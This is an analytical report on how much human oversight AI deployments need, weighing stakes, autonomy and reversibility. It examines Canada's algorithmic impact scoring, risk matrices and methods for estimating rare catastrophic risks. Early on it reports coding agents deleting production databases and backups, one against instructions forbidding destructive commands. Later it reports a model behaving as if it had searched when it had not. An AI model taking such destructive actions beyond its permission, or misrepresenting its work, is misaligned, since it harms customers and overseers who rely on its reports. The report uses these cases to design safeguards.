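The company could either keep backups for longer or check the addresses more often. Both make the same error more reversible.

### Two deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how an AI agent destroyed the website behind his online courses in February 2026. The site held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

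Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started to build everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates. He also copied over an archive from the old computer that contained the original file. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current file with the original, so Terraform's list now described the real course site. The agent then used Terraform to destroy everything on the list. Grigorev saw the message announcing this and let it continue because it sounded logical.

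The command also deleted the automatic backups. Around midnight Grigorev bought a faster support plan from Amazon, his cloud provider, which added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Without Amazon's copy, he would have permanently lost the data from older courses.

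A similar accident two months later did more damage to outsiders. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent hit a login problem while working on a test version of the system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

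Crane alerted Railway, the hosting company, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

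Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway had kept separate backups elsewhere in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. But restoring the database on Monday couldn't undo the confusion on Saturday.

In both cases, the owner recovered everything from a copy he hadn't known he could use. A company should therefore treat a deletion as reversible only if it has practised restoring the data. Grigorev now has software do this every night by building a new database from the latest backup and checking that it can read the data.

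Sometimes no copy of deleted work can be found, and it has to be redone. In October, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described a newspaper report that an agent had irrecoverably deleted an edited season of a reality show. The producers blamed a "technical breakdown" and did not confirm that an agent was involved. They are cutting the footage again, which means repeating months of editing and has delayed the show until 2027.

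### What it is worth to keep a choice open

When a decision is irreversible, waiting for more information can be better than going ahead, even if going ahead looks profitable on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked this out for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, when they know more about what the forest is worth, but they can't undo logging. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently that year.

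Suppose a company has a system that earns $10 million in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that in the second period it causes a loss of $150 million instead. The company finds out which outcome to expect at the start of the second period.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the system irrevocably | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | 4 |
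| Wait, then release it only if it is safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release it and withdraw it free of charge if it is dangerous | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |

Deciding later is worth 9, compared with 4 for irrevocable release and 0 for never releasing the system. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation omits the option of deciding later, so someone relying on it would choose release.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for what the calculation misses:

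option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning

For a company that has waited, choosing after learning is worth 9. If it had to choose before learning, it would do nothing, for a payoff of 0, because releasing the system in the second period would yield −6 on average. The option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. It can never be negative, because the company can always ignore what it learns. If waiting taught the company nothing, the option value would be zero, and even irrevocable release would be better than waiting.

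The ability to withdraw the system is worth the difference between 19 and the best the company could do without it. It is tempting to subtract the 4 from irrevocable release and get 15, but the company could also wait and get 9:

19 − 9 = 10

So the company should pay up to 10 in advance for a way to withdraw the system. If it pays only when it actually withdraws the system, which happens 10% of the time, it can afford much more. With a withdrawal cost of w, release is at least as good as waiting if

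19 − 0.1 × w ≥ 9, so w ≤ 100

The company could spend ten times a period's earnings on a recall and still do as well as if it had waited.

The value of being able to withdraw a release depends on discovering the danger in time. If the company had only a 50% chance of discovering it before the second period, a revocable release would be worth 11.5. An irrevocable release would still be worth 4 and waiting only 1.5, so the ability to withdraw would be worth 7.5 instead of 10. If the company had no chance of discovering the danger, the ability to withdraw would be worth nothing. Money spent on an off switch is therefore partly wasted unless the company also pays for monitoring to detect when the switch is needed.

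### Releasing in stages

In Arrow and Fisher's example, the authorities learn more about the forest while they leave it alone. With AI, a company may learn little by delaying a system's release, because some failures appear only in real use. It can instead release the system to a few people and watch what happens.

Suppose the company in the example learns nothing by waiting, but can learn whether the system is dangerous by releasing it to 10% of users in the first period. This earns 1. In the second period it releases the system to everyone if it is safe, which adds an average of 9. Even if it can't withdraw the system from the first group, a danger would cost only a tenth as much, or 15, with a 10% chance:

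1 + 9 − 0.1 × 15 = 8.5

That is more than twice the 4 from releasing it irrevocably to everyone at once.

The EU's code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A provider can first host the model for vetted users without releasing its weights, then expand access as monitoring results come in. If the risks become unacceptable, the provider may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Publishing the weights comes last because it can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similarly gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying how AI affects people's mental health.

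A small first stage can easily miss a rare danger. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Some harms also take longer to develop than the trial lasts. If a malicious user has written an attack program with a hosted model, withdrawing the model won't recover the program.

### Review before, repair after

Human review is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. If an action is easy to undo, the company can let the agent proceed, monitor the results and fix any mistakes.

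Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a review. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection. In deployment B, the agent can't take back an e-mail confirming an order, but a small mistake in that e-mail does little harm. Checking matters much more for an e-mail that would send one customer's records to another.

A company can also spend money on making actions reversible, which reduces the need for review. Suppose that B's whole $5 million loss would come from deleted data. For $10,000 a year, the company could keep backups that the agent can't reach. If they work, an accident costs only $200,000 in downtime, and they work nine times out of ten. The expected loss falls from $50,000 a year to

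0.01 × (0.9 × $200,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000) = $6,800

The backups save $43,200 a year, over four times what they cost. They also weaken the case for paying $36,500 a year to have a person approve the agent's 40 irreversible actions a day, because even a perfect reviewer could now save only $6,800 a year. The company could refuse the review under cost-benefit balancing, or under gross disproportion at a factor of 2 or 3, but not at a factor of 10. The company would do better to practise restoring the data, which would cut the expected loss by another $4,320 a year if it raised the success rate from 90% to 99%.

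Railway responded to the PocketOS accident with an undo function. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume from the company's website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletion was immediate. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to such commands too, and delays the deletion of backups. This protects customers even when an agent ignores its instructions, without anyone having to approve deletions. But 48 hours is enough only for errors that people notice quickly, such as a missing database.

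An undo function has to cover every route to the same action, and the agent must not be able to switch it off. Grigorev set up deletion protection after his accident, but he notes that someone could still remove it with a command. He therefore also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. Keeping deleted data for longer makes deletions easier to undo, but it also means keeping records that customers wanted gone. Backups cannot repair some harms, such as the loss of privacy when an agent publishes customers' medical records.

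### Delay is irreversible too

Sunstein objects that caution can also cause irreversible losses. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. Money spent on precautions may also be impossible to recover. When both caution and action risk irreversible losses, he thinks regulators have to weigh how likely and how large each loss is. Waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime.

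In response to arguments of this kind, the Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, says that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. Drilling for oil offshore and building nuclear plants both carry serious risks, but saving energy could replace some of the drilling with no appreciable risk. Companies that use AI often have a similar alternative. The company in deployment B can use an agent but delay its deletions by a few days, which loses almost nothing, so it doesn't have to choose between an unsupervised agent and no agent.

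This reply is weaker when no easy alternative exists. Suppose the figures in the two-period example are lives, and a medical system would save 10 people in each period but has a 10% chance of killing 150 in the second period instead. If the hospital waits, 10 people the system would have saved will die, and their deaths are as irreversible as any the system might cause. Waiting is still better, because it saves 9 people on average, while irrevocable release saves 4. But if the system would save 20 people in the first period, irrevocable release would save 14 on average and waiting still only 9. The hospital should then release the system at once, even if it could never withdraw it.

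## Combining stakes, autonomy and reversibility into one requirement

The extreme cases are easy to agree on. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wants "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and accepts lighter checks on low-risk ones. Deployments are harder to rank when one factor justifies more oversight and another justifies less. Deployment C has by far the highest stakes, but a user directs most of what the model does. The agent in deployment B can do much less damage, but nobody approves its actions.

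A regulator that wants a single level of oversight for each deployment has to combine stakes, autonomy and reversibility. It can add up points, multiply the factors, or use an override rule, in which one extreme value alone sets the level.

### Adding, multiplying and overriding

Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 (least worrying) to 5 (most worrying). A's model and B's agent act without anyone's approval, so both get 5 for autonomy. A gets 3 for irreversibility because an appeal can correct a wrong closure, but most claimants never notice the mistake. The last row adds a spam filter that permanently deletes advertisements without asking.

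| Invented scores | Stakes | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Sum | Product | Top level if a 5 for stakes overrides the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefits office's model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 30 | No |
| B: coding agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 60 | No |
| C: public general-purpose model | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 50 | Yes |
| Spam filter | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 | No |

Adding the scores lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. The spam filter therefore gets more points than a model that can wrongly deny people money. B ties with C, even though C's expected loss is 200 times as large.

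Multiplying the scores assumes that each factor scales the others, so autonomy matters little when there is little to lose. This correctly ranks the spam filter last but wrongly ranks B above C, because the scores understate the difference in stakes. C's disaster would cost 20,000 times as much as B's accident, but C's score of 5 is less than twice B's score of 3.

The regulator could fix this by making each extra point stand for a tenfold increase. Adding points would then be the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, because

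log(a × b) = log a + log b

The base-10 logarithm of B's $5 million loss is 6.7 and that of its 1% chance is −2, which add up to 4.7. For C, the logarithm of the $100 billion loss is 11 and that of the 1 in 10,000 chance is −4, which add up to 7. These sums are the logarithms of the expected losses, $50,000 and $10 million. But a company that has such estimates can multiply them directly, and companies are most tempted to use points when they don't have them.

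An override makes sense only if some harms are so large that nothing else about the deployment should lower its level. If a 5 on any factor triggered it, A, B and the spam filter would all join C in the top level. Full autonomy and irreversible actions are harmless when nothing important is at stake, so only stakes should override the other factors. The EU's list of high-risk uses is also a kind of override, but it depends on a system's purpose rather than the size of the harm.

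### Canada's points

Canada's federal government combines risk factors by adding up points. A department has to fill in a questionnaire before it starts using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The current version, in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's impact, including whether its effects are reversible, are worth up to 52 points, and questions about its data up to 55. The other 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

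The percentage score puts the system in one of four levels. At every level, the department has to test the system, monitor its outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties rise with the level:

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
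| Human decision | The system can decide alone | The system can decide alone | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The peer review duties come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other two rows follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision. An earlier version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same rules on human decisions and the same approvals at Levels III and IV, but required no approval at Levels I and II.

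The weakness of adding is easy to see here. Suppose a system has the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points anywhere else. Its score is

52 ÷ 169 ≈ 31%

That is only Level II, so the system could make irreversible decisions about people's health or rights on its own. It would need about 35 more points from the other areas to reach Level III, and about 77 of the remaining 117 to reach Level IV. A system that scored the maximum for data risk and nothing elsewhere would also be Level II, at 33%.

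In practice, a system with such severe effects would almost certainly score some other points, such as for using personal information. But a simple formula that cut off people's disability benefits using a few of the department's own records might not score many. An override that put any system with very severe and irreversible effects in Level IV would solve this problem.

The tool also handles missing information badly. Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that hasn't found out whether a decision is reversible therefore gets the same score as one that has shown it is reversible. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, when they should know more, but the instruction gives them little reason to find out.

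A separate set of questions gives up to 77 points for mitigation, such as consulting experts, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which moves it to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Good records and consultation are useful, but they don't make an irreversible decision easier to undo.

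The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed banning some uses altogether, such as police action against people based only on an AI prediction that they will commit a crime. A ban is the strictest override of a points system, because no score can make the use acceptable.

Even a correct level doesn't settle how good the oversight has to be. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, someone who had worked on the directive recalled that people wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also recommends safeguards for advanced AI comparable to those in nuclear power and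 aviation. That would make sense for a system like C but would be excessive for most systems that departments use to sort paperwork.

### The employment insurance model

One published assessment covers a system very similar to deployment A. Canada's employment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, and new information about a claim can trigger a recalculation of the benefit. There are about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The responsible department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department planned to close those with no predicted change so that officers could focus on the rest.

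Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show 30 points for this model:

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 18 | Mostly from using personal information, combining several data sources and connecting to other IT systems, at 4 points each |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for partly automating the decision, and 7 for choosing the mildest answer to seven questions about its effects |
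| Project | 2 | Service would be slow or inefficient without the system |
| Decision | 1 | The decision concerns social assistance |

The department seems to have used an older form, which had a maximum of 126 points according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. A score of 30 is 24% of that maximum, which falls in Level I. Level I required neither peer review of the model nor notice to claimants that the department was using it. Three more points would have put the model in Level II, which required both.

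Level I may well be right. The worst case that the department describes is that the model closes a recalculation that would have raised someone's benefit. Officers check random samples of the closed cases, and they recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But several of the answers needed a closer look:

- The department rated the effects as brief and reversible. Its explanation is a paragraph about reducing officers' workload, which doesn't address how an underpaid claimant would find out.
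- It gives the model a 90% accuracy rate for claims whose benefits don't change. This could mean that 10% of closures are wrong, which would be serious. It could also mean that the model fails to recognise 10% of the unchanged claims, which would only give officers some unnecessary work.
- It reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. It also earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other.

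A peer reviewer is supposed to catch problems like these, because a review starts by checking the answers and confirming the level. But Level I systems don't need a reviewer, so a department that wrongly scores its own system at Level I also avoids the check that would reveal the mistake. Canada could fix this by having someone outside the department check a random sample of Level I assessments, plus all those that scored within a few points of Level II.

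The 2024 draft would at least require notice at every level. This matters a great deal for a model like this one, because claimants can't ask about a decision they don't know was made.

### Pairing influence with consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guide *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has a simpler method, which combines two factors. The guide is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. Model influence is how much a decision depends on the AI compared with other evidence, which is close to autonomy. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. As either factor increases, so do the risk and the evidence the company should provide.

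In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequences of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, so the consequences are again high. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, so the AI's influence is low and the risk is medium.

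The second example shows that a company can earn lighter requirements by adding an independent check. This is a better reason for relief than Canada's mitigation points, because the check directly reduces the chance that an AI error will cause harm. But the method doesn't treat reversibility as a separate factor, and it needs a specific decision to assess. A general-purpose model like C has millions of users with different questions, so there is no single decision to assess.

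*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) puts the same two factors, influence and consequence, into a nine-cell table and matches each risk level to a form of human oversight. A bank's loan model is high on both, so a loan officer keeps the final decision. A hospital's scheduling model has medium influence and low consequence, so it can run by itself while staff watch for problems.

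Their table effectively adds influence and consequence, although it looks as if it multiplies them. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, every cell with the same sum has the same risk level. A has high influence and low consequence, since its mistakes cost $400 each, so its risk is medium. C's influence on a disaster is arguably low, since a malicious person would do most of the work, but the consequence is as high as possible, so its risk is also medium.

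### How a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Tables like this are called risk matrices, and many pair the probability of a harm with its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

For example, suppose a matrix counts a probability as high if it is above 50%, and a loss as high if it is above $50 million. A risk is low if neither is high, medium if only one is, and high if both are.

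| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 35% | $40 million | $14 million | Low |
| Second risk | 10% | $65 million | $6.5 million | Medium |

The second risk gets the higher rating even though its expected loss is less than half that of the first. This happens because risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve when probability is graphed against loss, and the rectangular cells of a matrix can't follow that curve exactly. Some pairs of risks therefore always end up in the wrong order, or in the same cell when they should be apart. Smaller cells reduce the problem but don't remove it.

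The matrix performs worse when larger losses are less likely, as they often are. In both rows of the table, the probability in percent and the loss in millions add up to 75. Among all risks with that sum, every risk rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low, so a company that used the matrix to decide which of these risks to fix first would do worse than if it chose at random.

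The proof assumes that risks should be ranked by expected loss, and someone especially worried about large losses might prefer to fix the $65 million risk first. But the matrix doesn't apply that preference consistently either, since it would also rate a 60% chance of losing $1 million as medium. Matrices are useful for a quick first sort when nobody has figures, but a company that has rough estimates of probability and loss should use those estimates directly.

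### A proposed schedule for the three deployments

The schedule below is an original proposal, not an existing standard. It uses an override for the largest harms and multiplication for everything else:

1. If a deployment could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, it gets an individual assessment and the heaviest oversight. These amounts are borrowed from California's SB 53, without its other conditions.
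2. Otherwise, the deployer estimates the expected loss and compares the cost of each measure with the loss it would prevent.
3. Autonomy and reversibility determine the kind of oversight. People approve actions beforehand if the actions are both serious and hard to undo. They check other actions afterwards.
4. If a system decides what people are entitled to, those people get notice and an appeal, whatever the calculation shows.

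| | Testing | Monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefits office's model | Recheck 300 random closures before launch and after each major update | Recheck at least one random closure every working day, and send each claimant a letter | An officer decides every appeal |
| B: coding agent | Practise restoring the backups, and test deletion commands after each change of model or tools | Check random customer records every week, and keep backups out of the agent's reach for 90 days | An engineer approves each permanent deletion |
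| C: public general-purpose model | Start with cheap tests of dangerous abilities and add realistic ones unless the model clearly fails; have outsiders evaluate it before release | Monitor all use with automated classifiers | Staff investigate serious alerts, and executives approve each wider stage of release |

In A, the letters are the largest expense, at $300,000 a year. If they raise the appeal rate among wronged claimants from 20% to 60%, claimants recover more than the letters cost when the model wrongly closes more than about 0.6% of claims. Under the fourth rule, the office should send the letters even if the error rate is lower.

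In B, most of the reduction in expected loss comes from the protected backups, which cost $10,000 and cut the loss from $50,000 to $6,800 a year. Human review can then be limited to deletions. If one action in 10,000 is a deletion, the engineer approves 73 a year. At three minutes each and $50 an hour, that costs about $180, compared with $36,500 for approving every action that can't be undone.

C gets the heaviest oversight because of the first rule, even though most requests are harmless and users direct most of the work. Its provider could spend up to $10 million a year under cost-benefit balancing, and up to $100 million under gross disproportion with a factor of 10.

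### What should move a deployment up or down

A deployment should move to stricter oversight when it gains new powers or its safeguards prove weaker than expected. If B's agent gets access to the backups, or a practice restoration fails, the $5 million loss is possible again, and the company should require approval for more actions until it has fixed the problem. A bad action that a reviewer stopped should also count as a reason for stricter oversight. If the office in A finds three mistakes in 300 rechecks, it should expect about 3,000 wrong closures a year and stop closing claims automatically until it knows what caused the mistakes.

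Missing information should also raise the level of oversight a deployment needs. Canada's tool gives an unknown answer the lowest score, but it would be safer to use the worst plausible score until someone finds out the answer. This could be unfair to a small office that can't afford much research, but often the research is as simple as trying to restore a backup.

A deployment should move to a lower level of oversight when there is evidence that it is less dangerous. If B's company removes the agent's permission to delete data, nobody has to approve deletions any more. A clean record can also justify less review, but only for actions that are common enough. At 73 deletions a year, the agent would need 41 years to complete the 3,000 deletions that could show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The company should keep approving deletions, since approving so few takes little work.

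C could move down if convincing tests showed that the model can't help with an attack even under favourable conditions. Having a small provider, or one that keeps good records, isn't a good reason to move it down. Neither is a few years without a disaster, which would be likely even if the risk were far higher than estimated.

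## Whether risk estimates miss rare catastrophes

The provider of deployment C could justify spending up to $10 million a year on oversight because the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the provider estimated that chance at 1 in a million, the limit would fall to $100,000 and most safeguards would look too expensive. There are four reasons to suspect that estimates for rare catastrophes are often too low: records rarely contain the event, the analysis may contain a mistake, nobody assigns the harm a dollar value, and some rules leave out rare risks.

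### Records that don't contain the disaster

Suppose that 100 regulators each watch a different set of 200 deployments like C for a year. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that a given regulator sees no disaster is

0.9999^200 ≈ 98%

About 98 of the regulators see no disasters. If they divide disasters by deployments, they estimate a risk of zero. The other two each see one disaster and estimate 1 in 200, which is 50 times too high. The average of all 100 estimates is about right, but almost all of them are too low.

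The rule of three gives the 98 regulators an upper limit instead of an estimate of zero, but the limit is 1.5% a year, or an expected loss of $1.5 billion. So their records are consistent with both a harmless model and one 150 times as dangerous as C.

The size of losses causes a similar problem. Losses are heavy-tailed if a few enormous ones make up much of the total. Adults' heights aren't heavy-tailed, because nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else, but the damage from wars and cyberattacks seems to be. In one common kind of heavy tail, called a power law, the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to

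x^(−α)

The smaller α is, the more the largest losses matter. In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) simulated samples of 1,000 losses with α = 1.25, which makes a loss ten times as large about 18 times rarer. The sample average was below the true average about 80% of the time. As with the regulators, a few samples that included a gigantic loss had averages high enough to offset the low ones.

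Taleb also gives a formula for how much of the true average comes from losses larger than any in a sample of n:

hidden share = Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and its value here is about 0.92. The hidden share averages 23% in a sample of 1,000 losses and still averages 9% in a sample of 100,000. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 wars and other episodes of mass violence across 2,000 years and estimated that the true average number of casualties was at least 1.5 times the recorded average.

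Cyberattacks are closer to the disaster in C. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150. It used the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss and calculated that an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times rarer. On that estimate, each tenfold step up in size adds about 1.8 times as much expected loss as the step below it (10 ÷ 5.5), so most of the expected loss comes from the largest events. But two distributions in which huge events are rarer fit the data about as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that losses from AI agents could also become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control tail risks.

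One objection is that no competent assessor would estimate a risk at zero just because no such event is on record. Insurers extrapolate from smaller events, as Henderson and colleagues did when they estimated that a $200 billion cyber loss should happen about once every 206 years. That estimate is very rough, and it varied by hundreds of years when they resampled their data, but it implies a risk above zero. An empty record is therefore mainly a problem for assessors who use no other evidence.

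### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The newest AI models have little accident history to extrapolate from, but researchers can extrapolate from tests. A provider might test a model on a thousand requests before the public sends it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict from the small test what the worst of the later requests will do:

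1. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. This can be tiny but is rarely zero, so even a test in which every answer was safe provides information.
2. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each one to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are.
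4. They extend the line to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, their method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data. But they never made forecasts for more than a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, whereas someone trying to misuse a model will change their requests until one works.

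Later work reduces the number of answers needed to measure p. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To need fewer tries, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and give less weight to answers that the original would rarely produce. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

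This requires access to the inside of the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only send prompts and read the replies, and as few as 200 can be enough. So far they have measured only excessively long and repetitive answers. They also generate their prompts artificially, and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often something will happen in real use.

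OpenAI has checked its forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later observed. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

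Even a perfectly realistic simulation can be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it does is about 10%.

All these methods estimate how often a model behaves badly, which is only one step towards a disaster. C's provider would also have to estimate how many people would try to use a harmful answer, how many would succeed, and how far the damage would spread.

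### Expert estimates and near misses

For those further steps, a provider can ask experts to write down their estimates and reasons separately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person, and then to compare and revise them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines written scenarios with numerical estimates, and treats how often disasters happen and how much each one costs as separate questions. It concedes that people may not anticipate every plausible route to an extreme outcome.

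The way the provider combines the answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose three experts put C's yearly chance of disaster at one in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. (These estimates are invented.)

| Method | Combined estimate | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | About 1 in 2,700 | $37 million |
| Middle estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| Average of the logarithms | About 1 in 22,000 | $4.6 million |

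If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average gives the correct expected loss. The other two methods discount the most worried expert's estimate as an outlier, which is sensible if that expert is careless but not if they know something the others don't.

Near misses can also help, because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one near miss in 100 turns into a disaster. If 1 deployment in 10,000 has a disaster, then 1 in 100 has a near miss, and each regulator with 200 deployments has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one near miss, compared with a 2% chance of seeing a disaster. The European Commission's code of practice has providers consider near misses when they identify risks, and reassess their safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks aren't acceptable.

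The ratio of near misses to disasters is hard to know. If one near miss in 10,000 becomes a disaster, the same record is far less alarming. Companies may also fail to notice near misses or prefer not to write them down, so a short list could mean either a safe system or poor monitoring.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

Even a careful estimate can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates the chance of a disaster, the result holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

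P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is really about 11 in a million, and ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1% chance of a mistake isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal checked them as carefully as the top journals do. Hospitals get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had ignored one of the reactions in the bomb.

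One of their examples is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth by creating an exotic substance called strange matter. In 1999, physicists calculated that the chance of this at a collider in Brookhaven, New York, was below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe this on a planet that had survived.

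The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. Ord and colleagues accept that mistakes are as likely to exaggerate an ordinary risk as to hide it, but they argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example is only 1.1 in a million, and the correction hardly matters. People could therefore choose whichever number supports their view on whether a project should continue. This makes the formula more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for replacing it. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability below 10^−40, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain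 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on a collider safety report, once spoke of such probabilities.

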